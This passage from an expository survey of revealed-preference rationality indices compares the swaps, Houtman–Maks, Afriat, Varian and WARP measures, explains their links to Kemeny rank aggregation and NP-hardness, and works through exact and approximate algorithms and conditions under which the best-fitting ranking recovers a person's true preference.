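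| {x, z, w} | z | w |
| {x, w} | w | w |

Ann's choice from the full menu conflicts with her choices from the two menus of three. Ben's full-menu choice conflicts with all three of his other choices, so Ann is more rational by the criterion. Discarding the full-menu choice makes either record consistent, so their Houtman–Maks scores are equal. The swaps total is 2 for Ann but only 1 for Ben, because a ranking with w first and x second leaves just one better option passed over in his record. Ribeiro concludes that the swaps index "can conflate homogeneity in choice with rationality".

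That conclusion is fair if rationality means avoiding conflicts between menus. The swaps index instead measures the distance to the nearest ranking, and Ben's choices are close to a ranking because he nearly always takes w. His single stray choice adds little to that distance, however many of his other choices it conflicts with.

Another of Ribeiro's examples favours the swaps index. Two people both take a from {a, b, c}, c from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, but the first takes a from {a, b} and the second takes b. Taking b adds a new conflict with the choice from the full menu. The Houtman–Maks index discards one choice for each person, while the swaps index is 1 for the first person and 2 for the second. In data from an experiment by Bouacida, the existing indices that Ribeiro examined disagreed with at least 20 percent of the comparisons the criterion could make.

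### The older indices and the same axioms

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing among these measures, as Mononen notes in *Computing and comparing measures of rationality*. Apesteguia and Ballester's axioms at least show where they part ways:

| Index | Continuity | Rationality | Concavity | Piecewise linearity | Ordinal Consistency | Neutrality | Disjoint Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
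| Swaps | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Houtman–Maks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Varian | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| WARP count | yes | if every menu occurs | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Money pump, two-choice cycles | yes | if every menu occurs | no | no | no | no | no |
| Afriat | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Apesteguia and Ballester state without qualification that the WARP count and their two-choice version of the money pump satisfy Rationality. The three-choice cycle is a counterexample, because both measures are zero for it. The axiom does hold when the data include a choice from every menu, since a cycle over three pairs must then conflict with whatever the person chooses from all three options. Both measures fail Concavity as defined, though a simple transformation would fix this.

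Varian's index fails Neutrality because prices attach to particular options, and it fails Disjoint Composition because it uses the largest budget cut in a menu. In the earlier example of a consistent record with one stray choice from the menu of all options, suppose the best option is also the cheapest. The budget must then be cut enough to make that option unaffordable whether she chose the second best or the worst, so Varian's index is the same for both mistakes.

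The WARP count can reverse their order. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 are ranked from best to worst, and the consistent part of the record consists of choices from {1, 2} (70 percent), {1, 3}, {2, 3} and the full menu (10 percent each). A stray choice of 3 from the full menu conflicts with the 30 percent of choices made from menus other than {1, 2}. A stray choice of 2 from the full menu conflicts with 80 percent, made up of the choices from {1, 2} and the full menu. The milder mistake gets the higher score because {1, 2} comes up so often.

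Afriat's index fails Continuity because a serious contradiction counts in full however rare it is, but not at all once its share reaches zero. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), which discusses the same index under another name, reports that extreme values often come from a single observation. It also notes that researchers have no real basis for calling a particular value good enough. Varian, for example, suggested an efficiency threshold of 0.95 for "sentimental reasons".

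The money pump index has a clearer unit because it measures violations in money. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, found many violations in a panel of household food purchases, but most involved little money. When they used the index as a statistical test that allows for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational.

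### Chips and juice

Apesteguia and Ballester applied the swaps index to the experiment that Harbaugh, Krause and Berry reported in *GARP for Kids* (2001), in which 70 of the 128 participants chose consistently. The participants were 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates in Oregon. Each received a packet of 11 pages, each listing three to seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice. They circled the bundle they liked best on every page, went through the packet again to make changes, and took home their choice from one page. Apesteguia and Ballester considered only rankings that put a bundle above another if it contains more of one good and no less of the other.

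The average swaps index was 0.13 for second graders, 0.07 for sixth graders and 0.08 for undergraduates. Harbaugh and colleagues had found much the same pattern by counting violations. But a participant can get a perfect score without choosing the bundles she wants. Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried economists as their adult benchmark, and most of the economists deliberately took all of one good because they knew this would keep their choices consistent.

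Among the 58 inconsistent participants, the rank correlation of the swaps index was 0.97 with the Houtman–Maks index, 0.83 with the WARP count and 0.51 with Afriat's index. The first figure is so high because most of the mistakes were mild. The swaps and Houtman–Maks indices have the same value for 45 of the 58, and 34 of those made just one mistake and passed over one better bundle. The experiment therefore offers few cases in which the two could disagree. Apesteguia and Ballester single out four participants to show where the measures diverge:

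| Participant | Houtman–Maks | Swaps | WARP count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 2/11 | 5/11 | 5/11 |
| 60 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 |
| 28 | 2/11 | 2/11 | 6/11 |
| 12 | 3/11 | 6/11 | 7/11 |

Participant 60 made three mistakes and passed over one better bundle each time. Participant 119 needs only two deletions, so the Houtman–Maks index ranks 119 as more consistent. The swaps index reverses the order because participant 119 passed over six better bundles in those two choices, compared with three for participant 60. With each bundle written as its quantities of the two goods, participant 119 chose (4, 1) from {(5, 0), (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4), (0, 5)}, and (2, 0) from {(2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 6)}. Any ranking that fits the other nine choices puts four bundles above (4, 1) in the first menu and two above (2, 0) in the second.

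A different ranking reduces the total to five. It puts (4, 1) above (1, 4) and (0, 5), so only two bundles in the first menu rank above the chosen one. However, it disagrees with three choices instead of two, because participant 119 also took (0, 3) when (4, 1) was available. The index is therefore 5/11.

The WARP count makes participant 28 look worse than participant 60, although two mild mistakes account for all of 28's violations. Afriat's index, by contrast, makes participant 12 look too consistent. A budget cut of 12.5 percent removes all of this participant's contradictions, while participants 28 and 119 both need larger cuts. But participant 12 made at least three mistakes and passed over six better bundles, compared with two for participant 28.

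## Pairwise choices and the computation of the ranking

When every menu has exactly two options, the Houtman–Maks index and the swaps index both equal the smallest share of choices that a ranking has to contradict. The swaps index penalizes each choice by the number of better options passed over, which is 0 if the person chose the better option and 1 if they chose the worse one. Houtman–Maks assigns the same penalties, so the totals agree for every ranking and the two indices have the same best ranking.

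In the two-frame data from the first section, a person faced each pair of x, y and z 100 times. She took x over y 55 times, x over z 55 times, and y over z every time. The six rankings contradict these numbers of choices:

| Ranking, best to worst | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 45 | 45 | 0 | **90** |
| y, x, z | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100 |
| y, z, x | 55 | 55 | 0 | 110 |
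| x, z, y | 45 | 45 | 100 | 190 |
| z, x, y | 45 | 55 | 100 | 200 |
| z, y, x | 55 | 55 | 100 | 210 |

Both indices are 90/300, or 0.3. Each pairwise choice agrees with either a ranking or its reverse and contradicts the other, so the numbers of choices the two rankings contradict add up to 300. One of them therefore contradicts at most half the choices, so neither index can exceed 1/2 on pairwise data.

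### Kemeny's rule and its relatives

Voting theorists call this calculation Kemeny's rule, after a 1959 proposal for combining many voters' rankings into one. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, defines the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs they order differently. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. A voter who ranks all the options in effect makes one choice from each pair, so this total is the number of pairwise choices the ranking contradicts. The two-frame data correspond to an election with 100 voters, of whom 55 rank x above y above z and 45 rank y above z above x.

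Peters divides the total into two parts. The first is the sum, over all pairs, of the smaller of the two choice counts, since every ranking contradicts at least that many choices. In the two-frame data this is 45 + 45 + 0 = 90. The second is the sum of the majority's margins on the pairs where the ranking goes against the majority. The ranking x above y above z follows every majority, so its second part is zero, while y above x above z goes against a majority of 55 to 45, which adds 10. All of this person's measured inconsistency therefore comes from choosing differently from the same pair. In the three-choice cycle of the first section, she faced each pair only once, so the first part is zero and the one contradiction comes entirely from the cycle.

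If the majorities form no cycle, an analyst can put the options in the order they imply. If they form a cycle, she has to decide which majorities to override. Graph theorists represent this problem as a graph in which each node is an option and an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser, weighted by the margin. They look for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes every cycle, which they call a minimum feedback arc set. In the graphs that Houtman and Maks used, each node was an observation, and the analyst deleted nodes instead of reversing arrows.

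In operations research, the linear ordering problem is to find the order of options with the lowest total penalty, given a penalty for placing each option ahead of each other option. Economists have used it to rank the sectors of an economy by what they supply to one another.

*Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) notes that Kemeny's rule meets the Condorcet criterion, which requires an option that wins a majority against each of the others to come first. In the two-frame data, x comes first because it beats both other options, even though each majority is only 55 to 45, and it would still come first with majorities of 51 to 49.

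### Larger menus as a table of pairs

Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the swaps preference is a linear ordering problem whatever the size of the menus. For each ordered pair of options, they define

c_xy = the sum of f(A, y) over all menus A that contain x.

The penalty for ranking x above y, written c_xy, is the share of observations in which the person chose y while x was available. A ranking's total penalty is the sum of c_xy over all pairs in which it places x above y. The analyst can compute this total pair by pair instead of choice by choice because each choice counts once for every option in its menu that the ranking places above the chosen one.

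In the 100-choice example of the previous section, a person faced {x, y, z} 60 times and {y, z} 40 times. Written as counts, the costs are:

| Option ranked higher | Above x | Above y | Above z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 15 | 5 |
| y | 40 | – | 27 |
| z | 40 | 33 | – |

The 27 consists of 5 choices of z from the larger menu and 22 from the smaller one. The total for the ranking x above y above z is 15 + 5 + 27 = 47, the same as before.

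Apesteguia and Ballester also prove the converse. For any table of costs, they construct a pairwise record in which the frequency of choosing y from {x, y} is proportional to c_xy, and the swaps preference of that record solves the ordering problem. Once the table is ready, the swaps preference is therefore no harder to compute for large menus than for pairs. The Houtman–Maks index has no such table, because its penalty for a choice is 1 whether the menu contains one better option or several.

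### What NP-hardness means here

Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Testing whether data are rationalizable is much easier, since a program only has to look for a cycle. Finding the best ranking for data that fail the test is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in a class called NP, including many scheduling and routing problems. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. No one has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, the conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

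Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. Later papers examined how few voters are enough to make it hard. In choice data, frames take the place of voters, so the question becomes how few frames are enough. Suppose that a person faces every pair equally often and that each frame accounts for the same share of her choices from every pair. With two frames the problem is easy, because the ranking from the more common frame is the only best one. It contradicts only the rarer frame's choices on the pairs where the two frames disagree, and no ranking can do better on any of those pairs. If the frames are equally common, both rankings are best.

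With three frames, the majorities can form a cycle. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard for four rankings but left the case of three open. Peters has since proved that it is also hard for three. The proof starts from a known hard problem, dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It turns the network into three rankings in which each node becomes a block of options with two equally good internal orders, one for each group. Each link adds options that can be placed with fewer disagreements when its two ends are in different groups, so the best division can be read from the best ranking. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the construction in July 2026. Peters simplified it with the help of AI models and verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

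These results concern the worst case as the number of options grows, so they do not imply that a record with ten options is difficult, or even one with a hundred options and few contradictions. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* develops exact algorithms that are efficient when the best ranking contradicts few choices. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* (2010) narrows the search by starting from good approximate rankings and looking for the best order close to them.

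### Two exact methods

The first method is an integer program, a minimization problem whose variables take only whole values. *Implementing Recommendation Algorithms in a Large-Scale Biomedical Science Knowledge Base* (2017) gives one for Kemeny's rule. It has a yes-or-no variable v_xy for each ordered pair, equal to 1 if x ranks above y and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, the program minimizes the sum of c_xy · v_xy subject to

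v_xy + v_yx = 1 for every pair, and

v_xy + v_yz + v_zx ≥ 1 for every three options, in either direction around the circle.

The first condition requires exactly one option of each pair to rank above the other. The second rules out cycles of three, because if all three variables were 0, y would rank above x, x above z, and z above y. Together, the two conditions also rule out longer cycles. Suppose w ranks above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. If y ranks above w, w, x and y form a cycle of three. If w ranks above y, w, y and z form one.

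A solver typically begins by allowing the variables to take fractional values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. It then splits the problem in two, setting a variable that came out fractional to 0 in one part and 1 in the other. The main difficulty is the number of conditions, which grows with the cube of the number of options. Ruling out three-cycles takes 323,400 conditions for a hundred options and more than 332 million for a thousand. *Implementing Recommendation Algorithms in a Large-Scale Biomedical Science Knowledge Base* reports that, with this many conditions, even the easier problem with fractions required too much computation to be practical. Cutting-plane methods reduce the computation by leaving out most of the conditions at first and adding those that the current solution violates.

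The second method, dynamic programming, builds the best ranking from the best rankings of smaller sets of options. It relies on the fact that the cost of putting an option at the top of a set depends on which options lie below it, but not on their order. For each set S, the program computes

best(S) = the minimum over a in S of [the sum of c_ab over every other b in S + best(S without a)].

In the two-frame data, the best order of {y, z} has a penalty of 0, and the best orders of {x, z} and {x, y} each have a penalty of 45. The total penalty is 45 + 45 + 0 = 90 with x first, 55 + 0 + 45 = 100 with y first, and 55 + 100 + 45 = 200 with z first. The program picks x because it gives the lowest total, then uses the stored result for {y, z}, which puts y next.

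*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) uses this method for a family of voting rules that includes Kemeny's. With m options and n voters, the running time is proportional to at most 2^m · m² · n. A computer can easily handle the million or so subsets of twenty options, but forty options have about a trillion subsets, and memory usually runs out before the number of options reaches forty.

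### A fast approximation

An analyst with thousands of options may have to accept a ranking that is only close to the best. A simple algorithm by Coppersmith and colleagues counts how often the person rejected each option in favour of another, then ranks the options from fewest rejections to most. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) calls it a 5-approximation, meaning that its ranking's total is at most five times the minimum. The guarantee applies when every pair comes up equally often.

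In the two-frame data, the person rejected x 90 times, y 55 times and z 155 times. The algorithm therefore ranks y first, x second and z third, which contradicts 100 choices. This is only 11 percent more than the minimum of 90, but the algorithm's ranking has a different option first than the ranking that achieves the minimum. The algorithm counts y's 100 wins over z in y's favor, although those wins are no evidence about whether y is better than x.

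The Copeland method instead ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority. Here x beats two, y beats one and z beats none, so the method finds the best ranking. For elections, its ranking is guaranteed to have at most four times the minimum total disagreement with the votes. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* compares approximation algorithms on whether they always put an option first if it beats all the others, and only the Copeland method does.

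A factor-of-five guarantee is useful only when the data are nearly consistent. If the index is zero, five times the minimum is also zero, so the algorithm finds a ranking that fits every choice. At an index of 0.3, five times the minimum is 150 percent of the choices, a bound that every ranking meets. For any ranking, either it or its reverse contradicts at most half of the choices, so the guarantee improves on this simple bound only when the index is below 0.1.

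### Discarding purchases and survey answers

When the choices are purchases from budgets, the Houtman–Maks index is harder to approximate. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, prove that it is NP-hard under four different consistency conditions, including the weak and strong axioms. Their proof starts from the independent set problem, which can be described as a host inviting as many guests as possible, no two of whom dislike each other. Each guest is represented by a good, and the record contains one purchase for each guest, in which the consumer spends her whole budget on one unit of that guest's good. If two guests dislike each other, each good was almost free when she bought the other, so the two purchases contradict each other. If they get along, each good cost twice her budget when she bought the other, so the two purchases do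 not conflict. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest possible guest list.

The same argument shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to keep even 1 percent as many purchases as the largest consistent set. On pairwise data, the analyst can always keep at least half the choices by taking any ranking or its reverse, whichever agrees with more of them. The proof requires as many goods as purchases, so it does not show that the problem is hard with only two goods.

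Cherchye and colleagues also show that Afriat's index is easy to compute. The same cut applies to every budget, so an algorithm can sort the possible cuts and find the right one by repeatedly halving the list. The Houtman–Maks index requires a separate decision about each observation.

The same contrast between testing and measuring appears in Seror's survey method, in which respondents answer the same questions several times under different constraints. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, September 2026) gives a fast test of whether one ideal point can explain all of a respondent's answers. A candidate ideal point determines in which of two directions the respondent would like to move from the answer in each round. n rounds allow up to 2^n patterns of directions, but He and Hu prove that at most 2(m + 1)n matter when the survey has m questions. For two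 questions and 19 rounds, that is at most 114 patterns instead of 524,288. The test must also check each observed answer as a possible ideal point.

Finding the largest set of rounds that one ideal point can explain is still NP-hard. He and Hu prove this by converting any record of T purchases into a survey with T + 1 questions and 2T + 1 rounds. The extra rounds all have the same answer, and every largest consistent set includes them. This restricts the ideal point so that the remaining rounds contradict one another exactly when the original purchases do. These surveys have far more questions than a real survey would. For a survey with 19 rounds, a program could run the fast test on all 524,288 subsets. He and Hu suggest an exact integer program as the next step for larger surveys.

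Economists have computed the Houtman–Maks index this way for purchase data of realistic size. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, treat it as a minimum set cover problem. Their program lists the cycles in the data, leaving out any that contain a smaller cycle, and records which observations would break each cycle if removed. An integer-programming solver then finds the smallest set of observations whose removal breaks every cycle.

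Dean and Martin tested the set-cover program on an experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 93 people each made 50 choices. The original method had failed to produce an exact index for six of them. If the largest consistent set has 41 choices, a naive search must first rule out more than 655 million larger sets. The program solved all six cases, each in under a quarter of a second. For one person, the earlier method had shown only that at least 31 choices were consistent, and the program found that the exact number was 43. It was also fast enough to compute the index for 25,000 simulated people choosing at random. In the worst case, the program can still be slow, because the number of cycles it has to list can grow very quickly.

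Other methods avoid listing the cycles. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015), in *Consistent subsets*, note that the 1985 algorithm is infeasible on larger data sets. They offer a very fast approximate method for two goods, and an optimization problem with both whole-number and continuous variables for any number of goods. Demuynck and Rehbeck (2021), in *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, also use integer programming to compute several measures of consistency.

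### Ties and near-ties

An exact algorithm finds the smallest total, but several rankings may share it. Apesteguia and Ballester showed that such ties have measure zero for the swaps index. This is because any two rankings have equal totals only if the frequencies satisfy a particular linear equation. The data sets that satisfy it have no volume in the space of all data sets, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. There are finitely many pairs of rankings, so the data sets that produce a tie between any pair also have no volume in total.

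Apesteguia and Ballester point out that this argument fails if the person chooses exactly once from each menu, because only finitely many records are then possible and some of them have tied swaps preferences. With three options, there are three menus of two and one menu of three, which allow 24 records. Six fit a ranking perfectly. Of the other 18, 12 have two or three tied swaps preferences. The share of records with ties approaches zero as the number of options grows, but only if the person chooses from every menu. Ten options already form 1,013 menus of two or more.

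Experiments usually have far fewer choices than that. In the experiment with chips and juice, each participant made 11 choices from menus that together contained 28 bundles, so at least 17 bundles were never chosen. Any ranking of the 28 must put two of these 17 next to each other, and exchanging them does not change any total, because the participant never chose either. Only the outside assumption that more of a good is better can settle their order. Without it, no participant in the experiment could have a unique swaps preference.

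Even when the best ranking is unique, a small change in the data can replace it with a very different one if the two fit almost equally well. If the person in the two-frame data had seen frame B 51 times in each 100 choices instead of 45, x above y above z would contradict 102 choices and y above z above x only 98. Option x would move from first to last, while the index would rise only from 0.30 to about 0.33. The axiom of Continuity requires only the index, not the ranking, to change gradually.

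Chance alone can produce such a change. Suppose the person makes the 300 choices again and each time independently sees frame A with probability 0.55. In about 13 percent of such records, she chooses y over x more than 50 times out of 100, and x no longer comes first.

An analyst can look for near-ties by computing more than one ranking. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) extends the dynamic program over subsets to return several distinct rankings that are optimal or close to it. With the integer program, the analyst can also reverse one comparison from the optimal ranking, hold it fixed, and solve again. In the two-frame data, requiring y above x raises the minimum from 90 to 100, requiring z above x raises it to 110, and requiring z above y raises it to 190. The data therefore strongly support ranking y above z, but give much weaker support to ranking x first.

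## When the best-fitting ranking is the true preference

An exact algorithm finds the ranking closest to a person's choices, but that ranking may not be her true preference. If her mistakes favour some options over others, the closest ranking will reflect the mistakes as well as the preference. Apesteguia and Ballester give a condition on the mistakes under which the closest ranking, as measured by the swaps index, is still the true preference.

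### The condition and the theorem

Let P be the person's true ranking. Her choices satisfy P-monotonicity if, for any two options with x P y,

Σ f(A, x) ≥ Σ f(A, y),

where both sums run over all menus that contain x and y. The inequality must be strict if the record includes choices from the menu {x, y} itself. Because the condition compares totals, she may take y more often than x from some menus, as long as x is not behind overall.

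Apesteguia and Ballester prove that if the data satisfy P-monotonicity, then P is a swaps preference. If the data also include every menu, P is the only swaps preference.

The proof starts from any other ranking and turns it into P by exchanging two adjacent options at a time. Any ranking that differs from P puts some option b directly above an option a that P ranks above b. Exchanging a and b leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so it affects only choices of a or b from menus that contain both. After the exchange, each choice of b from these menus passes over one more higher-ranked option, and each choice of a passes over one fewer. Since she takes a at least as often as b, the total cannot rise. Repeating this step eventually produces P, so no ranking has a lower total than P. If she has also chosen from the menu {a, b}, the exchange strictly lowers the total. P is therefore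 the unique best-fitting ranking if every pair of options appears as a menu.

In the earlier 100-choice example, these exchanges start from the ranking z above y above x and reduce the total from 113 to 107, then to 72, and then to 47, when the ranking is x above y above z.

Under P-monotonicity, the true ranking places every pair in the order with the lower entry in the table of pairwise costs. The majorities then form no cycle, and an analyst can find the ranking by sorting. The difficult computations of the previous section arise only when the majorities form a cycle. In that case no ranking satisfies P-monotonicity, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best-fitting ranking is the true preference.

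### Errors that keep the better option ahead

Apesteguia and Ballester show that three familiar kinds of error satisfy the condition.

In models of independent utility noise, each option has a fixed utility and receives a random shock at the moment of choice, and the person takes the option with the highest sum. The shocks within a menu are independent and have the same distribution. Suppose x has a higher utility than y, but the shocks make y win. Exchanging the shocks to x and y gives an equally likely case in which x wins. When x wins, however, the same exchange does not always make y win, so x wins more often than y.

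In tremble models, the person chooses the best option with probability above one half. When she trembles, she either picks one of the other options with equal probability or moves on to the second best, which she may also overlook.

In models of costly control, a person chooses the probability of taking each option, and precision has a cost. If she prefers x to y, a plan to take y more often than x is never optimal, because she could exchange the two probabilities and get a higher expected utility at the same cost.

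The ranking can be right even when the swaps index is close to its maximum. The person described earlier, who chooses among three options with probabilities proportional to 20, 19 and 18, has a swaps index on pairs of 0.48 out of a possible 0.5. But her choices fit the model of independent utility noise, so her swaps preference is her true ranking. Norman, who mistakes apples for oranges in Bernheim and Taubinsky's example, has an index of zero, but his swaps preference is wrong.

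The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the exact frequencies. The person with weights of 20, 19 and 18 chooses her best option over her second best only 51.3 percent of the time. An analyst would need about 4,100 choices from that pair to have a 95 percent chance of seeing her choose the best option more often.

### Where Houtman–Maks fails and where it does not

P-monotonicity does not guarantee that the Houtman–Maks index finds the true ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample in which the true ranking is x above y above z, but the person chooses z more often than y from {y, z}. P-monotonicity can still hold if the person chooses y more often than z across all menus. But with three options, the rankings x above y above z and x above z above y predict different choices only from {y, z}, so Houtman–Maks puts z above y. The 100-choice example has this structure, since y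 is chosen 33 times and z 27 times overall, but y is chosen 18 times and z 22 times from {y, z}.

But none of the three error models can produce such frequencies. Apesteguia and Ballester's proofs for these models show that the better of two options is chosen at least as often as the worse one from every menu containing both, not just in total. The best option in each menu is therefore the most frequent choice from it, and the true ranking agrees with as many choices as any ranking could. So the Houtman–Maks index recovers the true ranking under all three models as well.

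The two indices can differ in the long run only if errors follow different patterns in different menus. For example, a shop might move z to the front shelf whenever x is out of stock. The swaps index then has an advantage if choices from the larger menus outweigh the distorted ones.

### The ranking that makes the record most likely

For pairwise data, the best-fitting ranking also has a statistical justification. Suppose each choice contradicts the true ranking with probability e, independently of the others, and that e is below one half and the same for every pair. If a ranking contradicts D of N choices, the probability of the record under that ranking is

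e^D · (1 − e)^(N − D).

Each additional contradiction multiplies this probability by e/(1 − e), which is less than 1. The ranking with the fewest contradictions therefore makes the record most likely, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Kemeny's rule selects the same ranking here. The analyst can find it without knowing e.

The error rate e determines how strongly the data favour one ranking over another. In the two-frame data, x above y above z contradicts 90 choices and y above x above z contradicts 100. At an error rate of 30 percent, the record is about 4,800 times as likely under the first ranking as under the second. This figure depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If one frame produced all 45 choices of y over x, those choices are closer to one piece of evidence than to 45.

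If the error rate differs between pairs and the analyst knows the rates, a contradiction should carry the weight ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the error rate for that pair. A contradiction on a pair with a 10 percent error rate then counts about 5.4 times as much as one on a pair with a 40 percent error rate. The analyst can thus base the weights on evidence about how often people confuse particular options, instead of setting them by judgment.

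With larger menus, the same reasoning leads to different indices for different kinds of error. Suppose each step down the ranking within a menu multiplies an option's chance of being chosen by the same factor q, with q below 1. Each better option passed over then multiplies the probability of the record by q, so the swaps preference is the most likely ranking. Suppose instead that the best option in a menu is always r times as likely to be chosen as each of the others, with r above 1. Each choice that disagrees with the ranking then divides the probability by r, however low the chosen option ranks, so the Houtman–Maks ranking is the most likely.

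In the 100-choice example, the ranking x above y above z requires 47 swaps, and x above z above y requires 53. If each step down the ranking halves an option's chance of being chosen, the record is 64 times as likely under the first ranking as under the second. If the best option is instead twice as likely to be chosen as each of the others, the record is 16 times as likely under the second ranking as under the first, because the second requires discarding 38 choices instead of 42. Which index to use for a finite record therefore depends on whether a person who misses the best option tends to choose the second best.

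### Consumers with budgets

A consumer with a budget can choose among infinitely many bundles, so an analyst cannot count the ones better than her choice. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, instead measure the volume of the region these better bundles occupy within the budget. They prove a similar recovery theorem under two conditions. Where the consumer's choices spread out over the budget, she must choose better bundles at least as often as worse ones. Where her choices concentrate on particular points or lines, those bundles must be optimal. Both conditions apply to each budget separately, whereas Apesteguia and Ballester's condition applies only to totals.

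The proof relies on the fact that if a consumer picks a bundle uniformly at random from her budget, the average volume of better bundles is half the volume of the budget. This holds for any preference without broad regions of indifference, because the second of two randomly drawn bundles is then better than the first with probability one half. Similarly, a random choice from a menu of n options passes over (n − 1)/2 better ones on average under every strict ranking.

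Suppose a consumer usually takes her best bundle but occasionally picks one at random from the whole budget. Her random choices add the same amount to the total for every preference, so only her optimal choices affect which preference fits best. Lu and Netzer show that the best-fitting preference is then unique if the analyst observes choices at all prices and considers only continuous, monotone and strictly convex preferences, and if the true preference also satisfies a smoothness condition.

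Recovery can fail if the consumer makes more sensible mistakes. She may know to spend her whole budget but be unsure how to divide it between two goods. Her mistakes then lie along the budget line, where the theorem allows only optimal choices. With a single budget, the best-fitting preference ranks all the bundles on the line equally, because then none of her choices there count as mistakes. If all her mistakes lie on the line, an analyst can avoid this problem by treating the choice as one number, the quantity of the first good.

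That remedy does not always work. In another of Lu and Netzer's examples, a person buys insurance, and her risk aversion varies evenly around its true value from one choice to the next. The amount of risk she leaves uninsured is inversely proportional to her risk aversion, so her choices bunch together at the high-insurance end. The best-fitting preferences in the model have a risk aversion at or above the top of the range in which hers varies, so the index overstates how cautious she is.

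### Better options that go unnoticed

The swaps index can also fail in a simple choice between two options. Suppose a person prefers x to y but notices x only 30 percent of the time and y 90 percent of the time, independently, and takes the better of the options she notices. She takes x 30 percent of the time, takes y 63 percent of the time (90 percent of the remaining 70), and notices neither 7 percent of the time. The swaps index therefore ranks y above x, and more data would make the analyst more confident in this wrong ranking.

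This happens only if attention is quite uneven. If she notices x at least half the time, she takes x at least half the time, so y cannot overtake it. Good but obscure options, such as a small firm's product on the tenth page of search results, are most at risk.

Apesteguia and Ballester call models of limited attention a leading exception to their theorem and suggest the non-neutral swaps index, which can penalise different mistakes differently. In this example, the index puts x first only if the penalty for choosing x over y is more than 2.1 times the penalty for choosing y over x. An analyst could justify that ratio with evidence about what the person noticed, such as eye-tracking data or a record of the pages she opened. The analyst could not justify it from her choices alone, because someone who notices everything and prefers y about two times in three would choose in much the same way.

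The problem remains even if she pays attention optimally. In a model by Matejka and McKay that Lu and Netzer examine, learning about the options takes effort, so she relies partly on what she already expects. If y is usually the better choice, she may choose y more often than x even when x is better.

### A person who deliberates more and scores worse

In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu study a person who sometimes deliberates and sometimes follows intuition. She takes the best option when she deliberates, and otherwise takes each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching the option is. If the weights put the options in the same order as her preference, the swaps index recovers that preference. With the weights unchanged, more deliberation lowers the index.

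Their Example 5 shows what can happen when intuition and preference disagree. The true ranking is x above y above z, but the intuitive weights are 0.25 for x, 0.05 for y and 0.70 for z. The person faces {x, y, z} and {y, z} 45 percent of the time each, and {x, y} and {x, z} 5 percent each. Masatlioglu and Vu compare someone who deliberates 60 percent of the time with someone who deliberates 55 percent of the time. Their assumptions imply these values:

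| Deliberates | Takes z when y is available | Takes y when z is available | Swaps index | Houtman–Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.4441 | 0.321 |
| 55% of the time | 0.331 | 0.271 | 0.4433 | 0.361 |

In both cases, the swaps preference is x above z above y. This reverses the true order of y and z because intuitive choices from the larger menu are so often z. Choosing y from {y, z} then counts as a mistake, although it is what she does when she deliberates. The person who deliberates more makes this supposed mistake more often and gets the worse score.

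The two scores in this example differ by less than 0.001, and the swaps preference would be correct if the first person deliberated just over 60.3 percent of the time. The Houtman–Maks index gives the correct ranking and the correct comparison between the two people. Both people deliberate more than half the time, so the best option is the most frequent choice from every menu. This is the reverse of the 100-choice example, where the larger menu helped the swaps index and the smaller one led to the wrong result for Houtman–Maks.

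Masatlioglu and Vu's Example 6 is weaker evidence against the swaps index. It compares two people who deliberate 95 and 90 percent of the time. The index recovers the true ranking for both but gives the better score to the person who deliberates less. However, that person's intuition mostly picks y, while the other person's mostly picks z, the worst option. Both take a worse option in about 4 percent of their choices, but the slips of the person who deliberates less are milder, and the index is meant to take that into account.

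### Noise and frames with the same score

A person who chooses under two frames can have the same score as someone who makes random mistakes. Compare the two-frame data with the choices of someone who truly ranks x above y above z but errs on 30 of 100 choices from every pair:

| Menu | Two frames | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x 55, y 45 | x 70, y 30 |
| {x, z} | x 55, z 45 | x 70, z 30 |
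| {y, z} | y 100, z 0 | y 70, z 30 |
| Choices that contradict x, y, z | 90 of 300 | 90 of 300 |

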